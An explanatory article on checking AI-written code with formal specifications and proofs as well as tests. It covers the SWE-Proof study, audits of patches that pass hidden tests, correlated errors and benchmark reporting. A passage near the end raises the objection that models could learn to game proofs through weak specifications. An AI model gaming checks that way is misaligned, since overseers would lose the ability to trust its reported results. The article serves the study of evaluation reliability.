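The specification requires the smallest box that contains every point. Let $V$ be the list of points and $l$, $r$, $b$ and $t$ the left, right, bottom and top of the box. If $V$ is empty, the program must return "none". Otherwise:

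$$\forall (x,y) \in V.\; l \le x \le r \;\wedge\; b \le y \le t$$

In addition, each side of the box must touch at least one point. For the top, that means:

$$\exists (x,y) \in V.\; y = t$$

These are the two clauses of the largest-number task, applied to four sides. Without the second clause, a huge box around a small histogram would satisfy the specification.

The fix calls an existing function that returns the outline's points, with simplification either on or off. Proving that function correct would mean proving everything it calls as well. Ma and colleagues instead assume an axiom about it:

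$$\text{sampledVertices}(V, \text{false}) = V$$

In words, with simplification off, the function returns all the original points in order. The corrected program in Lean, with some names changed, is:

```lean
def bounds (verts : List (Rat × Rat)) :
    Option (Rat × Rat × Rat × Rat) := Id.run do
  match sampledVertices verts false with
  | [] => return none
  | p :: others =>
    let mut left := p.1
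    let mut right := p.1
    let mut bottom := p.2
    let mut top := p.2
    for q in others do
      if q.1 < left then left := q.1
      if right < q.1 then right := q.1
      if q.2 < bottom then bottom := q.2
      if top < q.2 then top := q.2
    return some (left, right, bottom, top)
```

The program starts with a box around the first point and widens it whenever a point falls outside. A suitable loop invariant is that the box contains every point checked so far and that each side touches one of them. When the loop ends, the invariant holds for every point that `sampledVertices` returned, and the axiom extends it to every point in the original outline. A version that left simplification on could not be proved correct this way, because the axiom doesn't cover that case.

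Matplotlib runs Python, though, so each issue also comes with an equivalent patch to the project's own code. Here, the patch makes Matplotlib calculate the limits from all the points. Write $A$ for the axiom, $S$ for the specification and $I$ for the Lean program. Lean has checked that:

$$A \;\Rightarrow\; \forall V.\; S(V, I(V))$$

This shows that the Python patch fixes the bug only if three unproved conditions hold: the real function satisfies $A$, the patch behaves like $I$, and $S$ captures what the issue requires.

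### Fuzzing, mutation and hostile reviewers

Ma and colleagues check the axioms by running the real functions on generated inputs. For the Matplotlib axiom, that would mean calling the function with simplification off and comparing its output with its input. A single mismatch is enough to reject an axiom. An axiom must also be about a function that the fix doesn't change. Otherwise, an agent could assume that the bug was fixed. This risk doesn't arise for most issues, because 350 of the 500 needed no axioms in any of the three languages.

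The researchers also compare each verified program with the patched project, usually on at least 100,000 inputs. They found no disagreements in about 130 million comparisons. Nagini programs are Python, so they can run directly. For Lean and Velvet, an agent first translates the program into Python, a step Ma and colleagues call the weakest link in the guarantee. A language model then compares the program and the patch step by step, looking for any difference that could change the result.

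Several checks test whether a specification is too weak. The verifier must reject the original buggy code and most mutated versions of the correct program. Verifiers rejected 99.2% of 25,457 such mutants, a total that includes mutants from a second benchmark. Language models also try to write wrong programs that satisfy the specification. The verifier determines whether each attempt succeeds, so this part of the audit doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

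One Django issue shows why this is useful. After deleting a record from the database, Django should clear the record's ID in memory, but a shortcut for simple records skipped that step. The fix is one line. Reviewers found that an early Nagini specification accepted two wrong programs. Both used information that the real code could get only by making an extra database query, but one of Django's tests allows exactly one query. The researchers rewrote the specification so that programs could not read that information.

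Reviewers then wrote 20 programs to attack the new version. Nagini rejected 18, could not translate one, and verified the last, which turned out to be correct. That program cleared the ID before the deletion and restored it if the deletion failed, and an equivalent patch passed all of Django's tests for the issue.

These checks mostly compare the specification with the developers' fix. The agents that write the specification see that fix and the hidden tests, and reviewers treat a disagreement with the patched code as a fault in the specification. If the developers made a mistake that their tests missed, the specification would probably require the same mistake.

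Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is not an end-to-end proof, because it depends on the axioms and on the match between program and patch. They treat the reviewers' verdicts only as evidence. A few issues needed special handling because they involved behaviour that the verifier's language could not express, such as an effect that depends on when Python imports a module.

### How many passing patches were wrong?

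Ma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 issues. Given only the issue and the project's code, the model produced patches that passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. A language model then audited each passing patch by writing new tests. A patch failed the audit if a new test failed on it but passed on the developers' fix. Only 58.2% of the 500 issues had a patch that also passed the audit.

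| | Issues | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the hidden tests | 425 | 85.0% |
| Also survived the audit | 291 | 58.2% |
| Passed the tests but failed the audit | 134 | 26.8% |

The 26.8% is a share of all 500 issues, although the paper describes it as a share of the patches that passed the tests. The share of the 425 passing patches is $134/425$, or about 32%. For comparison, stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected 19.78% of passing patches from 30 leading agents on the same benchmark.

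Better-aimed tests exposed the faults, and no proof attempt did, although the paper presents this result as verification catching what tests miss. The auditor could compare each patch with the developers' fix and look for an input on which they differed, much as a Codeforces user reads a program before hacking it.

The main text defines a fault as any difference from the developers' fix. Some differences may be harmless, such as a different response to an input that the issue never mentions, so the 32% could overstate how many patches were wrong. The appendix gives a stricter rule, under which a difference counts only if it violates the formal specification. It also describes the audit of these patches as not yet run, although the results tables include it. It is therefore unclear which rule produced the 58.2%.

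Newer models pass more of the hidden tests. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% on 1 September and describes the benchmark as saturated. That score doesn't show how many of the model's patches would pass the same audit.

### Giving the model a correct specification

The researchers then repeated the task with different kinds of help. In the rows that require a proof, the model also had to submit a verified program, and at least two of three language-model judges had to rate the program as matching the patch.

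| What the model had | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| The issue and the places to edit | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Its own specification | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Its own specification, proof required | 84.0% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| A correct specification | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| A correct specification, proof required | 95.0% | 94.0% | 93.6% |

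The first two rows involve no formal language, so each has a single result. A correct specification raised the average to 95.1%, about ten points above the result with the issue alone.

Part of the gain comes from the specification revealing which functions need changing, but how large that part is remains unclear. In the table, knowing the places to edit adds only about three points. But in four repeated runs with Nagini, the model averaged 92.3% with that information alone (range 91.4% to 93.0%), compared with 96.4% when it had the specification. On those figures, the specification's other information accounts for only about a third of the gain. For fixes that touched more than one file, the specification added nothing beyond the places to edit.

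Some specifications also contain information that is missing from the issue. One scikit-learn issue described a list of probability thresholds that could start with a number above 1, and suggested capping the values at 1. The developers instead made the first value infinity, and the hidden tests require this. A correct specification has to mention infinity, which gives away the answer. Ma and colleagues allowed such disclosures for 17 issues in Nagini, 37 in Velvet and 11 in Lean, and treat the results with a supplied specification as an upper bound.

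Also requiring a proof lowered the average by only 0.9 points. With structured English, which has no verifier, the score fell from 97.8% to 80.0% when the patches also had to pass an audit. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap left by tests. But for the formal versions, a verifier checked a separate program and judges compared it with the patch, while the audit of the English versions searched for inputs on which the patch itself failed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that nobody put the formally verified submissions through that audit, so the comparison can't show that formal specifications made the patches more reliable.

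### When the model writes its own

Writing its own specification did not help the model. In the four repeated runs with Nagini, it passed the hidden tests on 84.8% of issues, compared with 85.05% when it worked from the issue alone. It also read more than twice as much text per attempt. One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the proof usually came too late to guide the fix. When the task required both a patch and a proof, the model edited the project before it had a verified program in about three-quarters of attempts.

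In a separate task, the model had to write only a specification and a program that satisfied it. It almost always proved that the program met the specification, but only 56% of the specifications passed an audit by three language-model judges. The pass rate was 46.0% in Nagini, 60.0% in Velvet and 61.4% in Lean. The main fault was that 42.5% of the specifications covered too little of what the issue required. About 13% were unsound (too strong), and only about 4% were incomplete for the functions they described.

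A specification can describe one function perfectly but omit another that the fix also needs to change. It can also describe a function in too little detail, as with a Django form that asks for a date. Entering the year 1234567821345678 crashed the server because Python could not store the number. For impossible dates such as 30 February, Django already returned the user's numbers as text. The model extended that fallback to oversized numbers, so the form returned "1234567821345678-1-1".

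The developers wanted "0-0-0" for oversized numbers so that the form would reject the date as invalid. The model's specification allowed only two outcomes, a formatted date or a fallback, but did not define the fallback text. Nagini accepted the proof on the first attempt, and the patch stopped the crash but failed the hidden tests.

In that run, the model produced a verified program for 498 of the 500 issues, but 69 of the accompanying patches (14%) failed the hidden tests.

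Ma and colleagues audited the specifications that came with patches and found that 92.3% of those for failed patches were faulty, compared with 50.5% for patches that passed. A patch can therefore pass even when its specification is faulty. The higher rate among failed patches may arise because a faulty specification leads to a bad patch, or because the model misunderstands a difficult issue and gets both wrong.

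Some of the faulty specifications may also reflect missing information. In the specification-only task, the judges saw the developers' fix, but the model did not. A model could not deduce "infinity" from an issue that asks for a maximum of 1. Chance also affects the results. Over four attempts in Nagini, the model's specifications passed every time on 24% of issues, failed every time on 28%, and passed only sometimes on the rest.

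Training a model to write patches and proofs together has had mixed results. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* describes training a 35-billion-parameter model to submit a patch and a Nagini proof for each SWE-Proof issue. With help from a specialist model that stayed fixed during training, the share of patches passing the hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, and the share of attempts that fully verified rose from 76.1% to 88.1%. Without the specialist, verification rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, but the improvement in patches, from 62.4% to 68.8%, could have been due to chance.

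### Larger changes in SWE-bench Pro

Ma and colleagues also applied their method to the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The fixes for these tasks change an average of nine functions and 146 lines, compared with two functions and 14 lines in SWE-bench Verified. The method worked in every language for 242 of the tasks.

Of the other 24, two failed because of limits in particular languages, and 22 had no suitable specification in any of the three formal languages. Sixteen of the 22 mainly renamed or moved code, and hidden tests can check such changes in ways that the specifications cannot express. For example, if developers move a function to another file without changing what it calculates, a test can check that the function is available in its new place, but a postcondition about its output is equally true before and after the move.

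Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 61.2% of the 242 tasks when it had only the issue. It passed both the tests and the audit on 17.4%, so about 72% of the patches that passed the tests failed the audit. Larger changes can contain more mistakes, but also more harmless differences from the developers' version.

Giving the model a correct formal specification did not help here. It scored between 55.8% and 59.9%, slightly below its score with the issue alone. When the model wrote its own specification, the score fell to about 50%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the specifications led the model to focus on the central part of each change and neglect the rest. The result for structured English supports this explanation, since those documents tend to cover more of the required behaviour. With them, the model passed the hidden tests on 73.1% of tasks, though only 31.4% of tasks had a patch that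 also passed the audit.

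## Reading the two verdicts together

A developer who tests a program and also tries to prove it correct gets one of four combinations of results. In the table, "not found" means only that nobody found a proof.

| Tests | Proof | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Found | The program is right, or the tests and the specification miss the same fault | Run the specification on wrong outputs, and get new tests from someone who has seen neither the code nor the specification |
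| Passed | Not found | The program is right but the proof search was too weak, the specification is too strong, or the tests missed a fault | Run the specification on known right outputs, then on the program's outputs for many generated inputs |
| Failed | Found | The specification is too weak or excludes the input, the test is wrong, the program that ran differs from the one in the proof, or it hit a time or memory limit | Run the specification on the failing case |
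| Failed | Not found | The program is wrong, or the test is wrong and the proof search was too weak | Work out the right output for the failing case from the problem statement |

If the prover refutes the program instead, the developer can run the program on the input from the refutation and compare the output with the problem statement.

### A proved program that fails a test

Suppose the specification for the largest-number task requires only that no element exceed the result. The verifier accepts a proof of the program that starts its running maximum at 0. A tester then runs the program on [-3, -1, -2], expecting -1, and gets 0.

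The tester first checks the input against the precondition. The list isn't empty, so the proof covers it. Next, the tester puts the program's actual output, 0, into the postcondition. No element of the list exceeds 0, so the postcondition accepts it and the proof may well be valid. Finally, the tester compares the output with the problem statement, which asks for the largest number in the list. Since 0 isn't in the list, the specification is too weak to rule out a wrong answer.

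The same steps can also show that a program that failed a test is correct. If the tester had written -3 as the expected answer by mistake, a correct program would return -1 and fail the test. But -1 satisfies both the full specification and the problem statement, and -3 satisfies neither, so the test is wrong. When a task has several correct outputs, the program may have returned one that the test doesn't list.

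If the postcondition rejects the program's output, the tester can run the verified source code on the same input. If the source code gives the right answer, the fault is probably in the translation, the compiler or the code that passes data to the program. If it gives the same wrong answer, the tester should suspect the verifier or an assumption about a library. A program that gives no output may have run out of time or memory, and a rerun with higher limits would show whether its answer is right.

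A test can also fail because of a fault in the software that runs it. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had AI agents write tests for other agents' programs. They counted 323 of the tests as invalid because the tests failed even on the reference programs, but 282 of these failed only because the test software called them without their arguments. One agent whose correct program had failed for this reason worked out the cause from the error messages and left its code alone.

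### Passed tests, no proof

On simple tasks, a program that passes its tests but has no proof is probably correct. Amrollahi and colleagues accept this for most of their undecided programs. The proof may be missing for a trivial reason. Yang and colleagues describe proofs that failed because the model expected three things to prove and wrote a step for each, but Rocq had already proved two of them automatically, so the steps didn't match what was left.

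Whether a proof succeeds also depends on how the specification is written. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 had to specify a correct program whose requirement defined a rhombus recursively. Given the requirement and the code, the model wrote a recursive specification that the prover could not connect to the program's direct formula. Given only the code, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded at once. That proof is much weaker evidence that the program is correct, because a specification copied from a faulty program would contain the same fault.

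### How much a second check adds

For a wrong program, the chance of passing both checks is:

$$P(\text{passes both}) = P(\text{passes tests}) \times P(\text{proved} \mid \text{passed tests})$$

Suppose 10% of wrong programs pass the tests, and 10% are proved correct against a faulty specification. If the two errors are independent, 1% of wrong programs pass both checks. If the errors always have the same cause, the same 10% pass both, and the second check catches nothing that the first missed. If the correlation between the errors is $\rho$, the share that passes both is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$, or 3.7% when $\rho$ is 0.3.

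If 200 of 1,000 programs are right and all 200 pass both checks, tests alone would also accept 80 wrong programs, which is 29% of everything accepted. Adding an independent proof would leave eight wrong programs, or 4% of everything accepted, but a proof with the same blind spots as the tests would leave all 80.

Together, the two checks can also miss fewer faults than they would if their errors were independent. A proof against a correct specification catches every fault, including those the tests missed because the inputs were rare. Faults that come from misunderstanding the task are harder to catch, because the same misunderstanding can affect both the tests and the specification.

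In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked through this problem for safety systems by calculating how confident an expert should be that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. They note that doubts about the specification and about the tests' expected results are likely to be linked, so the second check adds less confidence than it would if the doubts were independent. In one fairly plausible example, the second check still cut the remaining doubt to a third.

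In another example, the expert was 99.96% confident after 10,006 passing tests, but a successful proof lowered that to 96.7%. The expert thought a proof was more likely to succeed against a wrong specification than a right one, so the proof raised the probability of a wrong specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold exactly those beliefs. But the reasoning applies well to specifications written by models, because an almost empty specification is the easiest kind to prove a program against. A surprisingly quick proof of a difficult program is therefore a good reason to reread the specification.

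### One misreading, two passes

In November 2026, Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, gave three Claude models a task about a gift card. The balance may never exceed \$500, a load of \$100 or more earns a \$5 bonus, and the program must reject a load that would take the card over the limit. The prompt left open whether the bonus counts in that check. On a literal reading, the program must accept a load of \$495.01 onto an empty card, but the bonus then raises the balance to \$500.01.

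All three models counted the bonus and rejected the load. Two further model runs turned the request into formal requirements without seeing the code, and they made the same choice. Each program passed its author's tests, and Shashank's software proved that each program met both sets of formal requirements. Yet each program broke the literal rule about which loads to accept. Counting the bonus is sensible, and the shop might well prefer it, but neither the tests nor the proofs showed that there was a choice to make.

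Shashank planted a conflict between rules in each of ten coding tasks. All 30 programs passed their authors' tests, but all 30 broke the request as he had interpreted it. We can infer little about ordinary code from this failure rate, because no program could have obeyed every rule in full. It is more useful to know that all three models resolved the conflict the same way in nine of the ten tasks, so their agreement was poor evidence that the request was clear.

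Faulty code can also lead a model to write weaker tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five models and asked the same models for tests. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its work didn't remove the difference.

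The tests written from the description were no more numerous than the other tests, covered no more of the code, and often triggered fewer of the faults. The likely explanation is that the other tests reached the bug but listed the buggy output as correct. The models in the study were mostly small, so the rates may differ for the strongest models.

A specification can also inherit a fault from the tests. The three original tests for the largest-number task all have positive answers. Suppose a model drafts the postcondition "the largest number in the list, or 0 if that is larger" and tries it on those tests. The postcondition accepts all three correct outputs, so the model keeps it. The program that starts at 0 then passes the tests and has a valid proof.

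### Keeping the sources apart

The simplest precaution is to have the tests written before the code, or by a model that hasn't seen it. Sion and April tested a version of this on three small web services, with 46 faults planted in correct programs. The agents' own tests caught 85.1% of the faults. A fresh copy of the same model wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the code and added more, and its tests caught 95.4%.

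The two sets of tests did equally well on all but 12 of the 46 faults. The study shows that a fresh model can fill gaps in the tests, but it doesn't show that one can correct a misreading of the specification, because the agents' programs were all correct. The first stage did help to expose unclear requirements. Working from the specification alone, the fresh model raised at least one open question in 91% of runs.

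Extra tests caused some false alarms. About 1% of the fresh model's tests were wrong, usually because they required something the specification left open. But one wrong test is enough to reject a program. Even after the researchers corrected the test software, the full set of tests rejected the correct program in eight of 15 runs.

The evidence on checking code with a different company's model is mixed. In the same study, GPT-5.5 checked programs by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and caught only 85.1% of the faults, no more than the agents' own tests did. This result covers only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared many pairs and found that checking with a model from another family often helped more than self-checking, partly because models favour answers that resemble their own reasoning.

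Even different models make many of the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs that agents had written in three languages from the same specification for a missile-launch system. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 115 times. A common mistake was to use the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

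A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. About a third of the trios still failed, on 416 inputs on average and 419 at worst. These figures are so close that most of the failing trios probably had the same shared fault.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 224 contest-style problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. Both studies compared programs with one another, so they are only indirect evidence about tests and specifications. But they make the 1% in the calculation above look optimistic when models write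 everything.

Disagreement between independent readings is more useful than agreement. In Shashank's study of hardware designs, two models separately formalised the same requirements. All 45 of their disagreements involved an error by at least one model. When they agreed, they were right nine times and wrong twice.

After the gift-card failure, Shashank added another model run, instructed to adopt whichever reading of an unclear phrase nobody had chosen. The extra run caught all three wrong approvals in the coding tasks, but also held back 12 of the 87 correct ones. He designed the step after seeing the failure, so it still needs testing on new tasks.

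### Should benchmarks require proofs?

Amrollahi and colleagues, a group led from Stanford, argue that benchmarks should reward proofs as well as passing tests. Each time researchers strengthen a test suite, models eventually pass it and someone finds another kind of bug that it misses. Even a larger suite is finite, so it can't guarantee that code is correct in general. They also worry that if benchmarks reward only passing tests, developers will train models to write code but not to prove it correct.

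That last concern looks weaker now because success rates on proofs have risen sharply since the paper's experiments, though well-known benchmarks such as SWE-bench still rely on tests. The argument about finite tests still holds, but it doesn't follow that proofs would catch more of the faults that matter in practice. In the main audits of HumanEval and SWE-bench, researchers found wrong programs by adding better tests or reading the code. Tests can also measure speed and check changes that are hard to specify, such as moving a function to another file.

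Amrollahi and colleagues accept much of this. They say stronger tests close many practical gaps, and they don't want benchmarks to abandon tests. They ask that leading benchmarks include tasks with proofs, a more modest demand than their title suggests.

They also answer the objection that models could learn to game proofs. A proof checker follows fixed rules, they argue, so the realistic weakness is a bad specification, which people can review. A specification has an exact meaning, even if a reviewer disagrees with what it requires, whereas a list of test cases leaves the general rule unstated. The kernel bug that let a checker accept a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture shows that the checker needs scrutiny too. The larger difficulty is that even exact specifications can be hard to review, and experts missed faults in VeriContest's.

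Alperen Keles, a software researcher, argued in December 2025 that developers should keep testing software as well as proving it correct. In a November 2026 sequel, Keles is more optimistic about proofs but objects to the phrase "formally verified software". Keles argues that a person can check a failed test directly, while a proof depends on definitions and machine models that are much harder to check. Keles wants developers to say which properties they verified and what they had to trust.

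Keles also argues that some software has no single definition of correctness. A database has fairly clear rules, but what counts as correct for a user interface depends partly on taste and on what users ask for. A developer could prove that a button is never off the screen, but not that people will find the layout easy to use.

Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to writing specifications and models. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells that kind of work, so they have a commercial interest in this view, but their examples are persuasive. In one, an AI model had to formalise the false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is 45). The AI model declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the false claim became provable.

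They also describe a request for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, including its method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. SWE-Proof's results independently support their view, since the AI model tested there was much better at proving programs correct than at writing adequate specifications.

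### What each check costs

| | Tests | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a task | Inputs, right outputs and sometimes a checker | A specification that people have reviewed, and often assumptions about libraries |
| Checking another program | Run the same tests, usually in seconds | Find a new proof, which may fail |
| After a change to the code | Run the tests again | Check the proof again and repair it if necessary |
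| After a change to the requirement | Correct the affected outputs | Change the specification, then repair the proof |

For a small problem, setting up the tests in HardTests can take only cents' worth of model calls, and setting up a specification in VeriContest can take only minutes of expert review. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that a benchmark needs each specification only once, however many models it evaluates.

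The proof is harder to reuse. At roughly a dollar per contest problem, proofs are affordable for a final evaluation, but the cost adds up when training on millions of programs. Developers can reduce it by first running the specification as a test and attempting proofs only for programs that pass.

Resolving unclear requirements also takes people's time. Shashank's automated review of a small program that reads durations took 43 minutes and left 13 open items. The review's questions are about the request, so each answer also applies to any other program written for the same request.

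### What a benchmark should report

Separate pass rates for tests and proofs don't show how many programs pass the tests and also have a proof. If 80% of a model's programs pass the tests and 60% have proofs, the share with both could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A benchmark should therefore publish the number of programs with both, with only a test pass, with only a proof, and with neither. *WybeCoder* (2026) comes close by plotting success on tests, proofs and both against the number of model calls.

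Reports should divide the programs without proofs into smaller groups. Amrollahi and colleagues ask leaderboards to report how many programs passed the tests but were neither proved nor refuted. That number is hard to interpret without the time, money and attempts allowed, since a larger budget would probably reduce it. Crashes and missing submissions should have their own category. *VerifierBench* (2026), which evaluates checking programs written by models, separates the correct cases that a checker rejected from those on which it gave no valid decision. For some models, the checkers rejected only slightly more than half of the correct cases they failed to accept, and gave no valid decision on the rest.

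A report of a proof rate should also describe the specifications. Vempaty and colleagues suggest reporting how many programs the verifier accepts, how many of those have a specification that refers to the task's separate definitions, and how many of those specifications reject wrong outputs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) recommends scoring preconditions and postconditions separately, and distinguishing those that are too strong from those that are too weak. In its example, the specification for a function that swaps capital and small letters covered only small letters and allowed any capital as the answer. The precondition was too strong and the postcondition too weak, which a single score would not show.

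Benchmarks should also list who wrote the code, tests and specification, and what each author had seen. Otherwise, readers can't judge whether passing the second check adds new evidence or repeats the first result.

For software that people intend to release, Sion and April propose a report on each requirement, with no overall score. In their example, a payment service must never charge twice when a user retries. The report gives the sequence of requests that caused a double charge and lists simultaneous retries on several servers as unchecked. They haven't yet tested whether such reports help people make better decisions.
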